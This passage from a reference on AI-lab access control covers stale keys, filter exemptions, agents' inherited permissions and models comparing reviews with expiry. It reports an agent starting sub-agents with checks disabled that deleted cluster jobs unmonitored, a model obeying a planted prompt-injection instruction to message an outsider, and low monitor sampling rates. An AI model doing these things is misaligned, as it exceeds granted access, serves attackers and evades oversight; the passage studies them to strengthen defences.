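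The difference between those periods suggests that Mythos Preview became available through an existing route. If so, the contractors gained access to a much more capable model without anyone issuing a new key, much as staff can gain access to new weights when a company saves them in a folder they can already open.

Anthropic checked the logs and considers the risk low. thezvi agrees that biological misuse is unlikely and would worry most about distillation. Anthropic's definition of a successful distillation attack involves roughly 10,000 transcripts, and the contractors would have needed to collect about 700 a day to reach that in two weeks. This would be easy with a script but very tedious by hand. Neither commentary reports any sign that the contractors collected transcripts for distillation.

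Anthropic ended the access quickly once it knew about the key, so most of the exposure came from the weeks before the tip.

### The exemption that covered 50,000 people

A filter exemption turns off a safety filter for a person, an account or a type of traffic. Developers need exemptions for some of their own tests. An exemption can give someone with ordinary query access much of what a reduced-safeguard model would, but it may not appear in the record of who is allowed to query the model.

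According to The Next Web, a flag meant only for internal use turned off the blocking biological classifiers on all traffic through Anthropic's human-feedback platforms. This exempted about 50,000 feedback contractors, apparently without anyone having decided to exempt them. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with those safeguards, until April 2026. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models as well as rate answers.

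Anthropic says the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It had Claude Sonnet 5 search what people had typed and flag harmful biological content. Of the 1,197 transcripts the model flagged, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams using the same systems and 378 from deliberate tests of the models' defences. Staff read the remaining 62 and found nothing clearly concerning, though a handful could have had harmful as well as harmless uses.

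This is reassuring about what happened, but less so about who could have had access. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors. It also thinks the discovery makes it more likely that other gaps of this kind exist.

Checking staff permissions one person at a time wouldn't have revealed the exemption, because it applied to a type of traffic. In their accounts of Anthropic's August risk report, The Next Web and thezvi both trace the gap to the internal-use flag. Neither mentions Anthropic blaming a missed review or a missing end date. The closest thing to an explanation is Anthropic's admission that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

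An end date could have worked even without a complete list. If the flag had expired every 90 days, someone would have had to renew it three times in those eleven months or find out why the filters had come back on. They might have renewed it without checking, but each renewal would have been a chance to ask which traffic carried the flag.

Exemptions that a developer grants on purpose need end dates too. In its February risk report, Anthropic lists manual vetting of users with classifier exemptions among its protections, and "evolution of access controls for exemptions" among its future work. Vetting helps establish whether a user is trustworthy, but they may stop needing the exemption a month later.

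An exemption granted to an organization can also cover people the developer never vetted. If an outside laboratory has 20 people on an exempt account and replaces five of them each year, 35 people will have used the account after three years, although the developer may have vetted only the first 20. Granting the exemption to named people avoids this, provided the laboratory reports who has left.

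### Agents that inherit a person's access

Delegated permission is authority a person gives a program to act for her. An AI agent may use her login or receive its own account with some of her permissions. If it starts other agents, called sub-agents, it may pass those permissions on to them.

According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task, and old instructions caused it to start sub-agents with their permission checks turned off. One sub-agent deleted a large number of jobs on one of Anthropic's sensitive clusters. Anthropic wasn't logging this employee's AI use, and its automated monitoring didn't cover the agents, so the company learned about them only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the sub-agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

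The employee may have been entitled to use the cluster, but the instructions were out of date. Someone had presumably written them when turning off the checks seemed reasonable. According to ai.rud.is, the checks were skipped because nobody had revisited those instructions. An access review wouldn't normally include an agent's instruction file, although here the file determined what the sub-agents could do. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the sub-agents from skipping the checks. In its August post on alignment and security, Anthropic says it is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

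Agents can also inherit filter exemptions. If an exempt agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions, an outsider might be able to direct an unfiltered model without having an account. Anthropic considered whether someone could get meaningful help with a biological weapon this way and judged it extremely unlikely. According to ai.rud.is, part of its argument is that anyone who could reliably hijack agents would already have a financial motive to use them for free computing on ordinary work, and no significant operation of that kind seems to have succeeded.

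That argument works better against large-scale hijacking than against a single attack. An attacker who wants one dangerous answer needs only one exempt agent, and may not need the method to work reliably. Ending each exemption when the task that required it ends would reduce the number of exempt agents, with little downside.

Monitoring is a poor substitute for ending access. ai.rud.is gives the rates at which Anthropic checks different kinds of internal traffic, from 100 per cent down to 0.02 per cent. The rate is 0.2 per cent for a broad category of requests involving tools outside the common agent software. If a forgotten agent in that category made 100 harmful requests and the monitor sampled each one independently, the chance of sampling at least one would be 1 − 0.998<sup>100</sup>, or about 18 per cent. At the 25 per cent rate for high-impact actions in common coding agents, the monitor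 would almost certainly sample at least one.

### How one task gathers permissions

A person might take 18 months to accumulate surplus access, but an agent can do it in an afternoon. For example, a researcher might ask an agent to test model X and report the results. The agent reads a set of test questions, queries a reduced-safeguard version of the model, starts a job to score the answers, and sends a summary to the team. It needs each permission for only one step. If it keeps them all until the end, it can still query the reduced-safeguard model while it writes the summary, when it no longer needs to.

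Agents make mistakes and sometimes follow instructions hidden in the material they read. Either can cause more harm if the agent still has permissions it no longer needs.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, propose a way to measure this. At each step *t* of a task, let *A<sub>t</sub>* be the permissions the agent could use, *R<sub>t</sub>* those that this step or a later one requires, and *H<sub>t</sub>* those that an earlier step required. The stale permissions are those in both *A<sub>t</sub>* and *H<sub>t</sub>* but not in *R<sub>t</sub>*. Counting them at every step and adding up the counts gives the exposure after last use:

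Σ<sub>*t*</sub> |(*A<sub>t</sub>* \ *R<sub>t</sub>*) ∩ *H<sub>t</sub>*|

One unit is one stale permission that stays available for one step. Suppose an agent reads a file, changes a setting and sends a message, and keeps each permission after using it. It has no stale permissions at the first step, one at the second and two at the third, for a total of three units.

The researchers also calculate a broader total that counts every permission the current step doesn't require, whether or not the agent will need it later.

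They wrote 12 workflows, four each for storage, communication and cloud operations. Each workflow has four to seven steps, and every step requires one new permission. They then replayed the same actions under four ways of managing permissions. The figures are averages across the workflows.

| Arrangement | When the agent has a permission | All unneeded exposure | Exposure after last use | Permissions left at the end |
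|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | everything available, throughout | 117.33 | 13 | 22.33 |
| Static task scope | everything the task requires, throughout | 26 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Monotonic on-demand | from the step that first requires it | 13 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Step lease | only during the step that requires it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Giving an agent only the permissions its task requires removes most of the unneeded access. But the agent still keeps permissions it has finished using, even if it received each one only on request. Only revoking those permissions reduces this leftover access.

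The scores follow from how the researchers built the workflows. If a task has *T* steps, each step requires a new permission, and the agent never loses one, the exposure after last use is *T*(*T* − 1)/2. Four, five, six and seven steps give 6, 10, 15 and 21, which average exactly 13. Longer tasks would score much worse under this formula, with 45 for ten steps and 4,950 for a hundred. Real agents use the same few permissions repeatedly, so their exposure would probably grow more slowly.

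Yu and colleagues also ran a small test with a real model, Qwen2 7B, which had to read an email, draft a reply, send it and archive the original in a simulated mail system. In 12 of the 24 runs, a delivery receipt that arrived after the approved reply contained an instruction to send a second message to an outsider. The model tried to send it in all 12. It succeeded in the nine runs where it still had permission to send, and the step lease blocked it in the other three. The model completed its assigned steps in all 24 runs.

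The test shows that expiry can stop a harmful action even when the model attempts it. It doesn't show how often that would happen, because it used one small model, one task and one planted instruction, and the repeated runs all had the same outcome. The timing also favoured the step lease, because the agent would still have had permission to send if the instruction had arrived just before the approved reply. The software doesn't generally restrict who receives a message.

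The step lease also depends on knowing in advance what each step requires. The researchers could supply this information because they had written the tasks, and they describe the result as an upper bound on what a real system could achieve. None of the workflows involved retries, alternative routes or a permission that the agent needed twice. In practice, an agent often returns to an earlier step after a failure, and a system that had withdrawn the permission would have to decide whether to restore it.

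OpenAI wants something similar for its own agents. Its job advertisement proposing to extend AccessManager to them describes permissions that are "action-scoped" and time-bound. An action-scoped permission might let an agent start one evaluation job on model X, whereas an ordinary one would let it start any job. The permission could also name the recipient, which addresses a weakness that the mail test left open.

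A real system also has to determine which permissions each action requires. Asking a person to approve every step would repeat the problem with Claude Code's permission prompts, which users nearly always approve. For a routine task, a company could write the sequence of permissions once and have software enforce it. Nobody can write that sequence in advance for an open-ended task, so a time limit on the whole task may be the best available protection.

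### What an inventory needs

A company needs an inventory of its keys, exemptions and agents, because it can't put an end date on one it doesn't know about. Each entry should have a named owner, a purpose and an end date. The entries below are invented.

| Item | Owner and deputy | Purpose | What it can do | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key | Researcher A; test lead | compare nightly versions of model X | query model X | 30 June |
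| Filter exemption | Researcher B; biology lead | measure refusals before launch | query model X without the biological filter | 14 June |
| Exemption for test traffic | platform engineer; safety lead | check that the filters don't break the platform | turn off filters for one test account | 7 June |
| Agent | Researcher C; data lead | remove duplicates from one dataset | read and delete files in one folder | end of task, or 24 hours |

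The owner should be a person, because a team's shared mailbox can go unread for months. The xAI case suggests that one person isn't enough, so the entry also names a deputy who receives the same warnings. When the owner changes teams, the deputy can take over the item or let it end. This links the inventory to the personnel record, which otherwise has no information about programs.

The purpose has to be specific enough for someone else to check, as with a request for a time-limited grant. The entry should also state what the item can do today. Adding a more capable model to a service should prompt a check of every key that could reach it.

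End dates are riskier for software than for people, because an overnight program that loses access fails. The company can reduce this risk by issuing a new key a week before the old one expires and accepting both during that week. If the old key is still in use on the last day, somebody has forgotten to update a program, and the owner can find it before it breaks.

A sub-agent should never have more permissions than the agent that started it, and it should stop when that agent stops. Otherwise, a researcher could end her agent and leave a dozen sub-agents running. Each sub-agent's entry therefore needs to name the agent that started it.

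It is better to build the inventory from the systems that issue keys and exemptions, then compare it with the traffic, than to ask staff for a list. Staff would leave out the keys and agents they have forgotten, which matter most. Suppose 2,000 different keys and accounts query the company's unreleased models over a month, and 1,700 of them are in the inventory. Each of the other 300 needs an owner or should be disabled. Both sources are needed because traffic alone would miss a key that someone uses once a quarter, and the issuing systems have no record of a flag that a program adds to its own requests. The comparison also depends on complete logs, which Anthropic's feedback platforms lacked.

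The company should give some warning before it cuts off an item without an owner, and should schedule the cutoff during working hours, when anyone who depends on the item can complain. If the item grants permission to copy weights, it may be safer to cut it off without warning and apologize afterwards to anyone affected.

There are too many agents to review one by one. If 500 employees each start 20 agents a day, the inventory gains 10,000 entries daily, and a reviewer spending ten seconds on each would need almost 28 hours to check one day's entries. Software has to fill in each agent's owner and end date at launch, and block the launch if either is missing. People can then concentrate on requests to run agents past the time limit, and on the standing keys and exemptions those agents use.

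## Reviews, expiry and removal on disuse compared in numbers

Access reviews, expiry dates and idle limits all leave some stale grants in place, and a simple mathematical model can estimate how many. The model is an illustration made for this reference with assumed inputs, so its results compare the methods but don't measure surplus access at any company.

Suppose a person receives one grant a month and needs each for an average of *m* = 3 months, though some needs last a week and others a year. Suppose also that a need has the same chance of ending each day, however long it has already lasted, so the lengths follow an exponential distribution.

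In the long run, the number of stale grants she holds equals the number of grants she receives per month multiplied by the average number of months each stays in force after she stops needing it. She receives one grant a month, so her number of stale grants equals that average. By the same rule, she holds three grants she still needs.

### Periodic reviews

Suppose reviews take place every *T* months, and each one catches a given stale grant with chance *p*. Reviewers never remove a grant that someone needs. When a need ends, the next review is *T*/2 months away on average. Catching the grant takes 1/*p* reviews on average, so it survives 1/*p* − 1 of them and lasts another *T* months each time. The average stale time is therefore

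*T*/2 + *T*(1/*p* − 1) = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2).

| Time between reviews | *p* = 75% | *p* = 50% | *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 10 | 18 | 234 |
| 6 months | 5 | 9 | 117 |
| 3 months | 2.5 | 4.5 | 58.5 |
| 1 month | 0.8 | 1.5 | 19.5 |

Baumer and colleagues write that organizations usually need to review access only once a year, but that some do so every quarter in case too few reviewers take part.

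Small improvements in reviewing matter most when reviewers are careless. With quarterly reviews, raising *p* from 5 to 10 per cent cuts the stock from 58.5 to 28.5, while raising it from 50 to 55 per cent cuts it only from 4.5 to 4.0.

A stock of 58.5 takes more than ten years to build up. After two years of quarterly reviews at *p* = 5%, the person has about 17 stale grants, compared with 21 without reviews. After five years, the person has about 36, compared with 57 without reviews. At *p* = 50%, the stock settles near its long-run level within about 18 months.

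In the long run, each quarterly review removes three grants per person whatever the value of *p*, because removals have to match the rate at which grants go stale. Reviewers who catch half of the stale grants remove three of six, and reviewers who catch 5 per cent remove three of 60. A steady number of removals is therefore not evidence of careful reviewing. The share of all grants removed is more informative, since it is 33 per cent in the first case and 5 per cent in the second.

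### Evidence on how many stale grants reviewers catch

The students in Baumer's experiment caught about three quarters of the unneeded permissions. At that rate, quarterly reviews would leave 2.5 stale grants. The 5 per cent figure comes from the case study in which reviewers revoked 1.2 per cent of grants. *Contributions to Data Quality in IAM* (Kern, 2026), a dissertation on identity and access management, reprints the study with its full counts. In one quarterly review at a European company with more than 15,000 employees, 855 reviewers had to decide on 71,464 grants. They kept 67,116, removed 887 and left 3,461 undecided.

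If 22.8 per cent of grants are stale, as the specialists estimate, these counts put *p* at 5.4 per cent at most. But the company's own data are consistent with a much higher figure.

Groll and colleagues looked for wrong approvals in the same review. Their software learned each reviewer's tendencies from their decisions, then simulated how the other reviewers would have voted on each approval, giving more weight to those who had decided similar cases. In one large application with 34,744 approvals and 383 removals, it flagged 33 approvals, and the researchers and the company's experts confirmed that 30 were mistakes. The researchers had chosen a strict setting to keep the list short, so 30 is a minimum. If all 383 removals were right, the reviewers caught at most 383 of 413 stale grants, so *p* was at most 93 per cent and could be much lower.

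The company also seems to change more slowly than the model. Its reviewers removed one grant for every 12 employees in the quarter, while the model's long-run figure is three per person. Either grants at the company seldom go stale, or the number of stale grants was still growing.

Baumer and colleagues' formal model of access reviews compares permissions before and after a single review. It doesn't represent time, so it can't be used to predict how permissions build up between reviews or how expiry would compare.

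### Expiry dates

Now suppose each grant lasts *L* months. The holder always renews a grant she needs. When a stale grant reaches its end date, there is a chance *r* that she carelessly asks for a renewal and gets it. The average stale time is

*L*/(1 − e<sup>−*L*/*m*</sup>) − *m* + *Lr*/(1 − *r*).

The chance that a need outlasts a term is e<sup>−*L*/*m*</sup>, so the first end date after the need ends comes, on average, *L*/(1 − e<sup>−*L*/*m*</sup>) months after the grant began. Subtracting *m*, the average time she needed the grant, gives the average wait for that end date. The last part of the formula adds the time from careless renewals, which average *r*/(1 − *r*) in number and last *L* months each.

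With three-month grants and *r* = 20%, the person has 2.5 stale grants. Monthly grants reduce this to 0.8. But if *r* is 90%, monthly grants leave 9.5 stale grants, more than twice as many as quarterly reviews leave when reviewers catch half of the stale grants.

When *L* is short compared with *m*, the wait for the first end date is close to *L*/2, as it is for a review. The stale time is then approximately

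*L*/2 + *Lr*/(1 − *r*) = *L*(1/(1 − *r*) − 1/2).

This is the review formula with *T* = *L* and *p* = 1 − *r*. Expiry after *L* months therefore works like a review every *L* months that catches a stale grant unless someone carelessly renews it. The match is close even when a grant lasts as long as the average need.

| Grant length or time between reviews | Careless renewals, *r* | Matching catch rate, *p* | Stale grants with expiry | Stale grants with reviews |
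|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 80% | 2.50 | 2.25 |
| 3 months | 50% | 50% | 4.75 | 4.50 |
| 3 months | 90% | 10% | 28.75 | 28.50 |
| 1 month | 20% | 80% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 1 month | 50% | 50% | 1.53 | 1.50 |
| 1 month | 90% | 10% | 9.53 | 9.50 |

Expiry does slightly worse because each term starts when access is granted, and a need is slightly more likely to end in the first half of a term than in the second.

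An end date by itself therefore has no advantage in this model. Expiry does better than a review only if it changes what happens when nobody acts, or if the company can repeat it more often.

### What happens when nobody acts

Suppose nobody acts on a share *n* of the stale grants in a review. If the default is to keep access, those grants stay in place. If the default is to remove access, the review removes them too, and *p* rises by *n*.

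In Kern's figures, reviewers left 4.8 per cent of the grants undecided. Removing those as well would have raised removals from 887 to 4,348, or from 1.2 to 6.1 per cent of the list. If the undecided grants were stale as often as the specialists' estimate implies, *p* would have risen from about 5 to 10 per cent, which in the model cuts the long-run stock from about 54 to 28. Removing the undecided grants would also have taken away some 2,700 permissions that people needed, about one for every four employees.

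The gain in *p* is only five percentage points because the reviewers answered nearly every item, almost always with "keep". Expiry could gain much more, since the holder has to act to keep the grant and may have forgotten it. If four in five holders ignore the warning about a grant they no longer need, *r* is at most 20 per cent, even if approvers accept every request. This advantage disappears if holders renew out of habit or by script. No organization appears to have published its value of *r*, so outsiders cannot check the number on which the case for expiry depends.

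A company can also change the default without using expiry dates, as GitLab does for access that a reviewer doubts.

### A measurement from internet domain names

The closest published comparison of expiry with active removal comes from research on internet domain names. In *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and colleagues (2026) counted records that were still valid after the domain ownership they depended on had ended.

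Two of the systems check ownership once and set no end date. At Maven Central, a public store of Java software, 15 per cent of 31,853 publisher names were stale. In the original version of the Ethereum Name Service, which links domain names to cryptocurrency wallets, nearly a quarter of 1,882 links were stale. About 2.7 per cent of web certificates, which expire, were stale.

These shares aren't directly comparable. The certificates belonged to newly registered domains that the researchers followed for about six months, while the other two systems had been accumulating stale records for many years. But new domains are unusually likely to disappear early, so the certificate figure is probably higher than it would be for the web as a whole.

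The way stale certificates ended is more useful evidence. Of the 675,000 that ended during the study, only 4.3 per cent were revoked, which cut their stale period by a median of 82 days. The other 95.7 per cent stayed valid until they expired. Careless renewal of a certificate is nearly impossible, because a former owner can't prove control of the domain. Staff grants would need an equally reliable check of who still works on a project to get *r* that low.

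The certificates also show the effect of a term that is long compared with the need. Nearly four in five of the domains behind the stale certificates disappeared within 18 days of registration, but most of the certificates were valid for 90 days. The median stale certificate outlived its domain by 75 days, much more than half of a 90-day term. The expiry formula also gives an average of 75 days for a 90-day term, no careless renewals and an average need (*m*) of 15 days. That value of *m* was chosen roughly to suit the data, so the match doesn't test the model, but it does show why a 90-day grant is a poor choice for a two-week evaluation.

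A newer version of the Ethereum service checks the domain's records every time someone uses a link, so stale links can't occur. More than 10,000 links have stopped working since late 2025 because the supporting record was gone. Under the older design, all of them would have stayed valid.

### The cost in renewals

Shorter terms mean more renewals of grants that people still need. Each needed grant requires 1/(e<sup>*L*/*m*</sup> − 1) renewals on average, which is 2.5 for a one-month term and 0.6 for a three-month term. With 12 new grants a year, each person has about 30 renewals a year with one-month terms and 7 with three-month terms.

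Careless renewals add to approvers' workload. With monthly grants, each person makes only three a year at *r* = 20%, but 108 at *r* = 90%. In the second case, more than three quarters of the requests that approvers see are for access nobody needs. Refusing some of them would reduce both the stock of unneeded access and the workload.

A monthly review that catches 80 per cent of stale grants leaves about the same stock as monthly expiry with *r* = 20%. The review requires 51 decisions per person a year, compared with 33 renewal requests under expiry. Expiry needs fewer because nobody has to decide about the grants that lapse, and because each new grant runs for a full month before anyone looks at it again. But a renewal usually takes both the holder's and the approver's time, so expiry saves time only if requests are quick or software approves the simple ones.

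The company could also set short terms only for the permissions that matter most, such as copying model weights. Suppose 40 people work on the model, and one of each person's 12 yearly grants lets them copy its weights. Quarterly reviews that catch half of the stale grants would leave the team with about 15 stale permissions to copy weights. Monthly expiry would leave about five if half of the stale grants were carelessly renewed. Keeping the grants that were still needed would take about 100 renewals a year for the whole team, compared with more than 1,200 if every grant lasted a month.

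### Removal after a period of disuse

Suppose the person uses each permission at random times, once a month on average, until she no longer needs it. The chance that a gap between two uses lasts longer than *D* months is e<sup>−*D*</sup>. A 90-day idle limit therefore has a 5 per cent chance per gap of removing a permission she still needs, and a 30-day limit has a 37 per cent chance.

If she gets the permission back whenever she next tries to use it, then with 12 new grants a year she would lose a needed permission about once a year under the 90-day limit and 13 times under the 30-day limit. A permission she no longer needs is removed when the idle limit, counted from her last use, runs out, so she holds an average of 2.3 stale grants at 90 days and 0.4 at 30 days.

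By these figures, a 90-day idle limit leaves slightly less surplus access than three-month expiry with *r* = 20%, and it replaces seven planned renewals a year with one unplanned interruption. Whether that is better depends on when the interruption comes, because one during an incident could be worse than all seven renewals combined.

The right limit depends on how often people use the permission. If someone uses it weekly, a 30-day limit would wrongly remove it in only about 1 per cent of the gaps between uses. If they use it once a quarter, even a 90-day limit would wrongly remove it in 37 per cent of gaps. A limit three times the average gap keeps the chance of wrongful removal at about 5 per cent per gap.

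The result for removal on disuse depends heavily on people stopping their use of a permission when they no longer need it. If they keep using one in ten of their stale permissions, the idle limit never removes those, and each person accumulates another 1.2 a year, or nearly four after three years.

### Faster project changes

The review formula doesn't contain *m*, so shorter projects alone don't change the number of stale grants that reviews leave in place. But someone who changes projects twice as often presumably needs new grants twice as often. The table keeps needed grants at three per person and varies how quickly they turn over.

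| | *m* = 6 months, 6 grants a year | *m* = 3 months, 12 grants a year | *m* = 1.5 months, 24 grants a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale: quarterly review, *p* = 50% | 2.3 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| Stale: quarterly review, *p* = 5% | 29.3 | 58.5 | 117.0 |
| Stale: three-month expiry, *r* = 20% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| Stale: one-month expiry, *r* = 20% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Stale: 90-day idle limit | 1.1 | 2.3 | 4.8 |
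| Needed renewals a year, three-month expiry | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Needed renewals a year, one-month expiry | 33 | 30 | 25 |

Halving the length of projects roughly doubles the amount of stale access under every method, and the methods rank in the same order. Staff need fewer renewals because more projects end before the access first expires. Short terms therefore take a little less work to run where projects change quickly, although staff also make twice as many new requests. A company that relies on reviews would have to review twice as often, or catch far more stale access each time, to keep the amount from rising.

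### Limits of the model

The formulas treat every decision as independent, so a grant kept at one review has the same chance of removal at the next, but real mistakes tend to repeat. Groll and colleagues describe two employees who had left the company. Their manager marked most of their permissions for removal, but a system administrator who didn't know they had left approved four others. The administrator would presumably approve the same four at the next review unless someone mentioned that the employees had left.

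The stock of stale grants can be much larger than the average *p* suggests if the same reviewers keep missing them. Suppose half the staff have reviewers who catch 95 per cent of stale grants and the other half have reviewers who catch 5 per cent. Quarterly reviews then leave about 30 stale grants per person, instead of the 4.5 they would leave if every reviewer caught 50 per cent. Nearly all of these grants belong to people with careless reviewers, so a company would gain more by finding those reviewers than by training everyone. The same applies to expiry if a few people renew everything by script.

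The assumption that needs end at random understates how well expiry works when a company can predict the end date. If every project and every grant lasted exactly three months, expiry with *r* = 20% would leave 0.75 stale grants instead of 2.5. Reviews every three months with *p* = 80% would still leave 2.25. But if every project overran by a day, each holder would renew for another three months, and expiry would leave about 3.7 stale grants.

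The model also counts all grants equally, although one forgotten permission to copy weights may be more dangerous than 50 forgotten permissions to query an AI model. It counts only access still in force, so it leaves out copies of the weights that people have already made.
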